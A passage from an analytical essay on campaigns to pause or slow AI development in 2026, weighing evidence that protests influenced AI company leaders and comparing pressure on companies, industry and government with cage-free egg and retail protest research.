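2. Test models for serious risks before release.
3. Set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.
4. Pace or pause AI development as a whole.

The campaigners' demand is among the hardest items on this list. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In terms of the tables, a company that slows down slightly gives its rival much less than the full 4. But he also said American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further.

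Much of the plan depended on governments. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. This was close to what Samin had recommended a year earlier. The companies never made the conditional commitment Trazzi had asked for, but by September their leaders were asking the government to help slow everyone down.

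### Did the protests bring this about?

The executives mostly pointed to other causes. Altman mentioned the breach, and Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Huamani and Chan note that the consensus followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, adds that Evan Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with Coxon, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Altman told Fortune that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable.

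Berkowitz also lists political reasons, though he does not include the marches. Data centres were unpopular, people were frightened, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted to act. By supporting limits, the companies might avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The timing doesn't suggest that the marches were the main cause either. Campaigners had marched to OpenAI more often than to xAI, yet the leaders of all four companies spoke on the same day, and Musk's abrupt change came an hour after Amodei's essay. The leaders were probably reacting to one another and to the same events. The next march was announced for 17 September (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*), too late to have influenced them.

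Still, campaigners had been asking for a pause well before the chief executives did. Axios wrote in July that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had once led the campaign for a slowdown, and that founders and chief scientists were now taking it up. Residents' protests probably also helped make data centres unpopular. These wider campaigns may have put more pressure on the companies than a few hundred people protesting outside their offices.

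Better evidence of influence could exist inside the companies. Emails or meeting notes from before a public statement might mention the protests, or a draft might contain the campaign's wording. Former employees could say whether executives worried about the marches or ignored them. The case for influence would also be stronger if a company that campaigners had targeted acted months before a similar one they had left alone.

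Campaigners can improve the evidence by recording their predictions. During the hunger strikes, Samin asked Trazzi to write down what he expected them to achieve, so that they could compare his predictions with events at the end of the year. If a group had predicted in July that Altman would endorse a slowdown by September, and named the meetings or reporters that would lead him to do so, its claim to have influenced him would be much easier to check than if it had only claimed credit afterwards.

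### Has any company made a binding promise?

By early December 2026, none of the four companies had publicly made a binding commitment to pause if the others did.

| Company | Closest statement | Why it is not a binding conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis would advocate a pause if all the others were willing | No promise about DeepMind's own work |
| Anthropic | It expects that it would slow or pause if others verifiably did | An expectation, which the company can revise |
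| OpenAI | Its charter promises to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI | Applies only if OpenAI is behind |
| xAI | Musk said Amodei was right | No promise of any kind |

The delays Anthropic still promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not qualify either, because none depends on competitors pausing, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

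Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after protesters blocked its front doors, but it had planned to start in November and may well have decided to postpone before they arrived. The delay was also not what the protesters had asked for. In the simple tables, a company that slows down alone gets nothing, but a real company with a lead can give up part of it and stay ahead.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Two days after the announcement, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarised an Axios report in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days at the same point, alongside compulsory risk assessments and independent audits. The difference between the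 wait Anthropic adopted alone and the one Amodei would like for every company roughly indicates how much caution Anthropic thinks competition prevents, though he may also have asked for more than he expects to get.

No law had followed by then. In September, David Sacks, who has served in the Trump administration, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. He repeated the accusation in December, after Anthropic's delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but was also suspicious, because Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A leader may gain more than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. This is one reason the equal scores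 in the tables can be misleading.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), emphasises that the risks depend on developers' choices. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with the company's expectation in June that it would pause if others did, and it supports Trazzi's complaint about the word. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly because the sacrifice would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed, he would have research restart as slowly as possible without letting China win.

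Giving independent evaluators permanent access to AI companies may be the most useful step towards a conditional pause, although campaigners did not ask for it. In September, Anthropic committed to providing this access, including office space, badges and laptops like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that much access could notice a secret training run within days or weeks, rather than the eight months in the example. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the audits will remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settle and publish the details. To make a joint pause safer, the evaluators would also need permission to tell rival companies what they found.

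## Is pressure better aimed at one company, the whole industry or government?

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, its rivals did not have to do the same, and only its own promise bound Anthropic to the new date. A law could impose a delay on every developer in a country, but legislators would first have to pass it. The developers could also agree on a delay among themselves. Campaigners with a few hundred supporters cannot press hard on one company, the whole industry and government at once, so they argue about which to target.

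### The case for each

People who target companies say executives can act quickly. Sam Altman announced changes to OpenAI's Pentagon contract within days of the backlash, and Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli unit seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a 2026 review of research on animal welfare campaigns, adds that a large company influences many suppliers. Campaigners who persuade such a company do not have to change the public's habits first or wait for legislation.

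Legislation can take a long time. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and a narrower successor, SB 53, became law a year later. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly. But as Transformer points out, the campaign's committee was founded in 1787, 20 years before the 1807 Act abolished the trade, and slavery lasted another three decades. People who expect superhuman AI soon think they have less time than that.

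Others object to singling out any one company. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety see certain companies as "good guys", but that all of them are "participants in the same race to the bottom".

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators called on all frontier AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They were the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They did not want the framework to replace laws, but they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Legislators have little reason to understate what legislation can do, which makes that admission somewhat more credible.

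PauseAI wants governments to act. Its *Theory of Change* says "we do not expect any single company to pause", and the group doesn't expect any single country to pause either, because of the race to develop AI. It therefore wants an international treaty, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging, but the bans were easier to achieve because no army depended on blinding lasers and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs.

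PauseAI plans to use protests to raise awareness and recruit members, and then have volunteers lobby politicians for the treaty. A protest outside a laboratory could therefore succeed on PauseAI's terms even if the company ignored it.

| Measure | One company | The industry, by agreement | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | Months or longer, because rivals have to negotiate | Usually years |
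| Cost to campaigners | Low for a small demand | Higher, because several companies must agree | High, because opponents spend heavily |
| Reach | One company, plus any spillover | Every company that signs | Every company in the territory |
| Enforceability | Bad publicity and new protests | Outside checks, if the members accept them | Fines and court orders |
| Durability | Until the company changes its policy | Until members leave | Until a later government repeals it or a court strikes it down |
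| If a company defects | Campaigners have to start again | Others may leave too | A regulator can punish it, unless it is abroad |

Opponents can make pressuring the government very expensive. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to support candidates who favor AI development and oppose those who do not.

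Government action that does not go through a legislature is also less durable than the table suggests. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it 15 months later. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer, at 29 months, and Google's promise not to build AI weapons lasted almost seven years. Statutes are harder to undo, but the European Union has postponed parts of the AI Act it passed in 2024.

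### What the untargeted companies do

A campaign against one company would reach almost as far as one against the whole industry if the company's rivals changed too. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied when this happens in *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008). They tracked the spread of health benefits for employees' unmarried partners, including same-sex partners, through the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

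When a company with a history of giving in to activists adopted the benefits, other companies could dismiss the decision as another concession. Adoption by a company known for resisting activists was more persuasive because it suggested that the benefits made business sense. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose record of opposing communism made it easier for him to open relations with China.

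This complicates the advice to pick the company most likely to concede. If a sympathetic AI company has a 60 per cent chance of conceding, and each of its four rivals then has a 5 per cent chance of following, a campaign would win concessions from an average of 0.72 companies. If a stubborn company has only a 20 per cent chance of conceding, each rival would need a 65 per cent chance of following to match that. The sympathetic company is often still the better target, but another safety report from Anthropic would probably influence the industry less than a first one from a company that had always refused to publish them.

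Tactics also matter. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) describes a 2009 campaign against Russell Athletic, a clothing maker that had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to unionise. United Students Against Sweatshops pressed universities, Russell's largest institutional customers, to drop the company. Students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the universities they targeted, but other universities did not follow. Their administrators told the researchers that a university should not cave in to intimidation.

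The students then brought workers from the closed factory to speak on some campuses. Their talks persuaded targeted universities and many others. More than 75 major universities pledged to cut ties with Russell unless it reopened the factory, and within a year the company conceded.

The evidence comes from one campaign, and the workers' tour followed the sit-ins, which had already made the factory an issue. Briscoe and colleagues think disruption can make later persuasion easier. Administrators also have an obvious reason to say that evidence, not threats, persuaded them. Still, the case fits the AI record fairly well. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face breach gave executives at several companies something to consider, whereas a blockade of one company mostly gives its rivals a reason to improve their security.

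### What Target learned from Walmart's protesters

A protest against one company can also encourage its rival. *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations* (Yue, Rao and Ingram, 2013) examines Walmart and Target, the two largest American discount retailers, between 1998 and 2008. Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores, faced 805 protests and opened 1,234. Target proposed 1,110, faced 74 protests and opened 1,046. In 77 per cent of the places where Target proposed a store, Walmart had proposed one within 15 miles in the previous three years, so Target could see how residents reacted.

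The researchers estimated how protests against Walmart changed the chance that Target would propose a store nearby. They controlled for local income, population, politics and other influences, and separated places where Target had experience in the local market from places where it had none.

| Earlier events nearby | Target's chance of proposing, with local experience | Without local experience |
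|---|---|---|
| One more anti-Walmart protest not led by a union | Down 0.7 percentage points | Down 2.1 points |
| One more protest with complaints specific to Walmart | Up 0.3 points | Up 1.6 points |
| Walmart withdrew after every protest instead of none | No clear change | Down 4.2 points |

These changes are larger than they look because Target rarely proposed a store in any given place. Union-led protests had no clear effect. Yue and colleagues argue that Target discounted them because a national organisation's views may not reflect those of local shoppers.

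Complaints specifically about Walmart attracted Target, which could then enter as "the un-Walmart", as Hayagreeva Rao explains in Day's *Big Box Protests Can Be a Big Deal*. General complaints about big stores did not reliably keep Target out, but campaigns for a legal limit on store size did, since a limit would apply to Target too. Walmart was more cautious, and avoided places where people had protested against Target, whether their complaints were about Target itself or about big stores in general.

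QuitGPT's complaints about OpenAI's executives and Pentagon contract were similarly specific to the company, and Anthropic benefited as the alternative. A campaign that wants every developer to change would do better to target a practice they all share, and better still to propose a rule on it. The parallel with Target is limited, because Target used the protests as free market research on whether shoppers would welcome it, while an AI company deciding whether to train a model learns less about its customers from a march in San Francisco.

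### Cage-free eggs, from ballot to boardroom

Animal welfare groups have pressed companies, an industry association and governments over the same practice, keeping hens in small wire battery cages. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) gives the history from the viewpoint of Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' main funder.

| Period | Main targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
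| 2005–2010 | Universities, willing companies, state voters | Early pledges from companies such as Whole Foods and Unilever; a 2008 ballot measure in California |
| 2011–2014 | Congress | No federal law |
| Early 2015 | Food service companies | Pledges from Aramark and Sodexo |
| From September 2015 | Fast food chains | A pledge from McDonald's, then Taco Bell, Wendy's and others |
| 2016 | Food manufacturers and grocers | Pledges from Walmart, Kroger, Safeway and the rest of the 25 largest grocers |

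The attempt in Congress began with a deal in which the Humane Society of the United States stopped campaigning for ballot measures, and the egg producers' trade association joined it in asking for a national law requiring larger cages. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the bill because they feared the precedent. Congress refused to pass it, so three years of work produced no binding rules, even with the egg industry's support.

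When the deal collapsed, most of the major groups agreed to concentrate on cages and went through the food business one sector at a time, so that each company would feel pressure from its direct competitors. They usually met a company first and showed it the campaign they were planning. Many companies pledged at that point. Those that refused faced petitions, undercover videos, street protests and advertisements near their headquarters. The groups also helped willing companies with the practical work and held sessions for food buyers that lasted days.

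By April 2017, more than 200 American companies had pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70 per cent of the non-organic flock. Open Philanthropy had given $3 million in grants, or about $15,000 a company. That figure makes the grants look more cost-effective than they were, because McDonald's and several others pledged before the money arrived. Bollard concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after those first pledges.

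The sequence also fits Briscoe and Safford's finding. Whole Foods and Unilever were known for social responsibility, and their early pledges did not start a wave of similar pledges, whereas McDonald's pledge did. But McDonald's was also the country's largest egg buyer, so its size may explain the wave as much as its reputation does.

There is some evidence that the campaigns caused the pledges. According to Faunalytics, a 2018 analysis by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, found that many large companies had pledged right after a campaign targeted them. Some announced their pledges jointly with the campaigners, and pledges stopped when the campaigning did. This is stronger than the evidence for most AI protests, though a company might have been about to change anyway. Nobody has yet compiled a full record of which companies each group approached, when and how.

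### Did the companies keep their promises?

Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported that by July 2025 companies worldwide had kept 92 per cent of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, and thought this was a good sign for the next deadline.

The share of early pledges that companies kept turned out to be a poor guide to how many later ones they would keep. By February 2026, according to Faunalytics, companies had kept only 64 per cent of all the pledges due by the end of 2025. More than 1,000 of those pledges were due in 2025 alone. If about the same number had been due earlier, and companies had kept 93 per cent of them, they had kept only about 35 per cent of those due in 2025. Companies that found the change easy had probably chosen earlier dates.

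Some companies abandoned their cage-free egg policies. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, presents findings from the Humane League, one of the campaigning groups. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had gone fully cage-free, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed their 2025 deadlines. Kroger also missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026).

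When a company misses the deadline for a pledge, campaigners can only start again, as the Humane League did with Marriott and Hilton. Both hotel companies then made broader pledges with tighter timetables. A campaign against one company therefore takes more work than its first victory suggests, because someone has to keep checking for ten years and be ready to protest again.

Hens' conditions changed a great deal. About 6 per cent of American laying hens were cage-free in 2015, and the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the share at about 48 per cent in May 2026. One researcher had estimated that the share would have to reach 75 per cent by 2025 for companies to keep all their pledges.

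State laws account for some of the increase, since ten states now ban battery cages or restrict the sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years that controlled for legislation. Each new corporate pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges. The study cannot rule out that companies pledged more readily where farms were already changing.

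The laws and the pledges also helped each other. Egg producers spent $10 million trying to defeat California's 2008 measure. It took effect in January 2015, just before the wave of pledges, and had already pushed producers to change. By the time Massachusetts prepared to vote on a similar measure in 2016, many companies had made pledges, and the industry did not fight it, according to The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement*. Producers that already have to remove cages for their biggest customers have less reason to oppose a law that makes their competitors do the same.

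Even these laws can still be challenged in court. The US Justice Department sued California over its cage-free rules in July 2025 and Michigan in January 2026 (Amundson and Block, 2026). A federal judge dismissed the California case in March 2026, ruling that the government had not shown it had standing to sue, but allowed it to refile, according to Silicon Canals.

### Why AI is harder than eggs

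American producers report that cage-free housing costs at least 8 to 19 per cent more than cages, and they can recover the difference by charging more for the eggs. A supermarket that keeps a cage-free pledge stays in business and sells much the same product, but an AI company that stops training new models gives up what its investors are paying for.

Unlike AI developers, supermarkets are also not in a race. If Kroger breaks its promise, the hens that supply Hershey are no worse off, so keeping 64 per cent of the pledges achieves roughly 64 per cent of the benefit. But a conditional pause kept by only 64 per cent of frontier developers would soon collapse.

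Another difference is how quickly AI is changing. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their pledges. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double more than 20 times in 6.57 years.

The campaigners' other large effort, the Better Chicken Commitment, has been less successful. It requires more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and independent checks for chickens raised for meat. It raises production costs by 6 to 22 per cent, roughly as much as going cage-free. Yet by February 2026 companies had kept only 6 per cent of the commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of the companies had not reported any progress. Faunalytics attributes part of the gap to these campaigns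 starting later, and part to the number of separate changes they ask for.

Demands on AI companies vary in the same way. Publishing a safety report before each release takes little work, and an outsider can check in a minute whether a company has done it. The egg campaigns, with their sector-by-sector pressure and public league tables, are a reasonable model for that kind of demand. "Solve alignment before you go further" has many parts and no agreed test, so a company could promise it for years and nobody could prove it had broken the promise.

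### Three appeals in two weeks

In September 2026, people who wanted to slow AI kept looking to others to do it. On 3 September, state legislators asked the companies to act because government was too slow. On 12 September, the companies' chief executives backed a slowdown, and Dario Amodei's plan for one depended largely on governments. Campaigners then turned to a city.

Barmann noted that Stop the AI Race's 17 September march would come just after OpenAI postponed its plan to sell shares to the public. The route passed OpenAI and Anthropic on the way to City Hall, where the organisers wanted officials to declare an AI emergency and pause development in the city.

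The city probably couldn't have done much. The companies have offices there, but they train their models in data centres elsewhere and could move researchers across the bay. City Hall was a convenient target because the mayor was nearby and might have felt obliged to answer, just as DeepMind was convenient for campaigners in London. A city government is less able than a state or national one to reach every developer.

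At the "Freeze AI Now" protest of 20 October, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI, but their demand was for Congress to regulate AI. Others made the same demand at rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. KQED reported signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, organised the protest. An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke.

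This protest took place outside OpenAI but could work without a response from the company, so it didn't depend on persuading a company that is racing its competitors. However, the size of the crowd there is a poor measure of the event, because members of Congress would care more about the number of cities involved and the unions' support.

### What campaigners had won from government by December 2026

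The clearest results were state laws. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Each law covers every large developer that operates in the state, including companies that activists have never protested.

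California's and New York's laws are still modest. Neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was bringing in every 20 minutes in February 2026. The laws mainly give outsiders information, which campaigners can use against a company that breaks its own rules.

Campaigners seeking federal action had a bill in Congress, but it had not become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Protesters at Anthropic's headquarters demanded the same ban that month, and Congress could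 apply it to every American developer.

The midterm elections improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto.

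So by December, pressure on government had produced binding disclosure rules in three states, and pressure on companies had changed a few individual contracts and policies. Neither had produced binding limits on the pace of development. Campaigners who mainly want information from developers have good reason to favor state laws. Those who want a pause also have more reason to target government than companies, because only governments can punish a company that abandons a pause, though no legislature has yet come close to passing one.

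### Chip suppliers

PauseAI proposes a shortcut, arguing that the whole industry would have to pause if any one of three suppliers stopped. It says that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. As a secondary target, each would affect the industry far more than a university or an advertiser would.

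The argument is weakest for Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so some leading developers could continue during a strike at Nvidia. TSMC and ASML are harder to avoid. But if ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and developers could keep using the chips they own. The supply of computing power would take years to stop growing, and most campaigners want a pause to begin long before then.

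None of these companies has much reason to agree, either. AI chips bring in most of Nvidia's revenue, so it would lose more from a pause than almost any of its customers. The public does not buy ASML's machines, so it cannot boycott them. PauseAI's alternative, lobbying the governments with power over the suppliers, is more plausible. The Dutch government already prevents ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. It imposed the restriction under American pressure and for strategic reasons, but this shows that a government can control this part of the supply chain.

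### Data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have had more visible success than people who march on AI companies. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that residents had helped to block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion) by March 2025. It counted another $98 billion between late March and June 2025.

These campaigners have an advantage over the San Francisco marchers, because a county board can refuse a building permit. Their complaints about water, noise and electricity bills are also easy for a local official to understand. Yue and colleagues found that retailers learned most from protests by local people and from proposals for binding limits, which suggests that developers will take these campaigners seriously.

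But blocking a project doesn't always set the company back. Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) found in *Trouble in Store* that Walmart proposed stores in many places as a cheap way to see where people would protest, then withdrew from those that looked troublesome. A data centre developer can do the same. If it applies in five counties and builds in the one that doesn't object, a tally of local victories will include four blocked projects, even though the developer has built the only one it needed.

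Delays may therefore matter more than refusals. A shortage of sites slows every company that needs them, so it favors one developer less clearly than a boycott does, though it does help companies that already have plenty of computing power. It may also send new projects to other countries. The residents also have no stake in a pause. Many would be satisfied if the data centre were built somewhere else, which would give people who fear superhuman AI only the months of delay that the move caused.

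## How can singling out a company damage the campaign?

Blocking a company's doors is more likely to make the news than handing out leaflets, but people who read about the blockade may like the campaigners less. If the public sides with the company, its executives have less reason to concede and politicians have less reason to help the campaign. Executives who feel their company has been singled out may also fight back, or suggest that its critics are working for a rival.

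### What extreme tactics do to public support

For *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on this loss of sympathy, with 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). They called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The extreme tactics included blocking highways, vandalism and inflammatory language. The experiments covered progressive and conservative causes, including animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to abortion.

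In each of six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its activists used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. They tended to see the tactics as immoral, which made them identify less with the activists. People who sympathised with the cause reacted this way too. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives' support for anti-abortion activists fell after they read about the activists blocking a clinic entrance.

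Activists may not expect extreme tactics to reduce public support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics, and those who were willing thought the tactics would increase public support.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how one group's tactics affect support for other groups in the same movement. Participants read about a group that used either moderate or radical tactics, then about a separate moderate group whose description was always the same. The experiment on animal rights had about 1,100 participants, and the one on climate change had about 1,650.

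The radical animal rights activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, threw blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. The radical climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Experiment and measure | First group moderate | First group radical | Change in standard deviations |
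|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.49 |
| Animal rights: support for the separate moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.14 |
| Climate: support for the separate moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 | +0.14 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 | +0.13 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and a rise of 0.14 standard deviations is small. A person who had read about the radical group would support the moderates more strongly than a person who had not about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The radical group lost more than three times as much support as the moderate group gained.

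A group's demands affected its own popularity even more than its tactics did. Support for the first animal rights group was about 1.1 standard deviations lower when it wanted to end all human use of animals than when it wanted to improve farms. But the radical demands did not clearly raise support for the moderates. Stop AI, which wants to destroy most existing general-purpose models, may therefore lose more sympathy through its demands than through its blockades, without making PauseAI look more reasonable.

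### How far do the experiments conflict?

Willer and Feinberg worked on both papers, and in both, a group that used extreme tactics lost support. The main findings can both be true because one paper measured support for the movement that used those tactics, while the other also measured support for a separate group.

Studies disagree about whether extreme tactics reduce support for the wider cause. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that they did, while Simpson and colleagues found no such effect on their questions about animal rights and climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a newer experiment in which support fell for the disruptive activists but not for climate action. Extreme protests made participants more concerned about climate change than moderate ones did. People may separate a cause from its activists more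 easily when they already know the cause well, and far fewer people have a settled opinion about a conditional pause in AI development than about climate change.

Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favored the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade by one group and, four months later, a lawful march by another may remember both simply as the work of "AI protesters". Opponents can encourage this by treating the groups as one.

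James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, raises a different objection to the work of Feinberg and colleagues. He argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, but in real life an extreme protest usually reaches far more people than a moderate one. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2 per cent, or 200. A blockade that reaches 200,000 and wins over only 0.5 per cent gains 1,000 supporters.

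But if the blockade puts off 0.5 per cent of those people, the campaign loses 1,000 supporters, and the extra publicity makes things worse. Five of the six experiments had no comparison group that read about no protest, so they show that extreme tactics do worse than moderate ones, but not whether extreme tactics do worse than no protest. Ozden thinks this matters little, since activists usually choose between kinds of protest. But his own argument depends on the comparison with no protest, because more attention helps only if the average viewer becomes more sympathetic.

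### Hunger strikes and blockades

None of these experiments treated an ordinary protest against a single company as an extreme tactic. The moderate animal rights group demonstrated outside meat producers' headquarters, so a peaceful march to OpenAI's office should not cause the same backlash.

Hunger strikes are harder to classify. Many people would not consider them extreme in the experiments' sense, because strikers block nobody and harm only themselves. But a hunger strike puts heavy moral pressure on one person, and campaigners disagreed about whether the strikes of September 2025 portrayed an executive as a villain.

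A hunger strike outside a company's office can arguably damage the campaign. Passersby will wonder why the person in charge doesn't come down and talk, and an executive who cannot agree to the demand will look callous whatever the reason. That could alienate executives who share the protesters' fears, and the public may see the strike as emotional blackmail.

On the other hand, a hunger striker appeals to the executive's conscience, which would make little sense if the executive were a villain. This defence works better for Michaël Trazzi, who wanted only a public statement from Demis Hassabis, than for Guido Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop immediately. Hassabis could have ended the confrontation with a one-sentence statement. Dario Amodei could have offered Reichstadter a meeting, but agreeing to the main demand would have meant giving up his company's business.

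Stop AI's blockades at OpenAI are closer to what the researchers tested. They resemble the blocked clinic and the obstructed meat producers' offices, although the protest at the offices also involved far more disturbing behavior. Stop AI probably loses some sympathy when it barricades an entrance. PauseAI might gain a little, especially because it expelled Stop AI's founders and requires its protesters to obey the law.

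However, the public may not notice the distinction, because the groups have similar names and a shared history. Goldman reports that Stop AI took part in the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, where Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave a speech. A group that wants to benefit from the contrast has to keep its distance in public, which makes joint marches harder.

Blockades also take activists' time and can put them in jail. In December 2025, Reichstadter was jailed for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. In 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail after a conviction connected with an AI protest. The headline *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (Al Bawaba, 2026) suggests how an arrest can win sympathy, but it mentions her age and not her demands. Similarly, when more than 100 people protested at Anthropic in November, several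 headlines were about the four arrests.

### Threats and violence at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. People had called the police to say that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. No attack followed. According to Goldman, Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

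On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime, at best", according to Olga Rodriguez (2026), in *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*.

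Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, as Gloria Rodríguez (2026) reports in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Two days after the first attack, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people, but they had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama, and Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman.

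The two main cases involve very different links to campaign groups. Kirchner helped found Stop AI, which says it removed him in 2025. Moreno-Gama had no known role in any group. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online forum, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had also joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him it would, he stopped posting there months before the attack.

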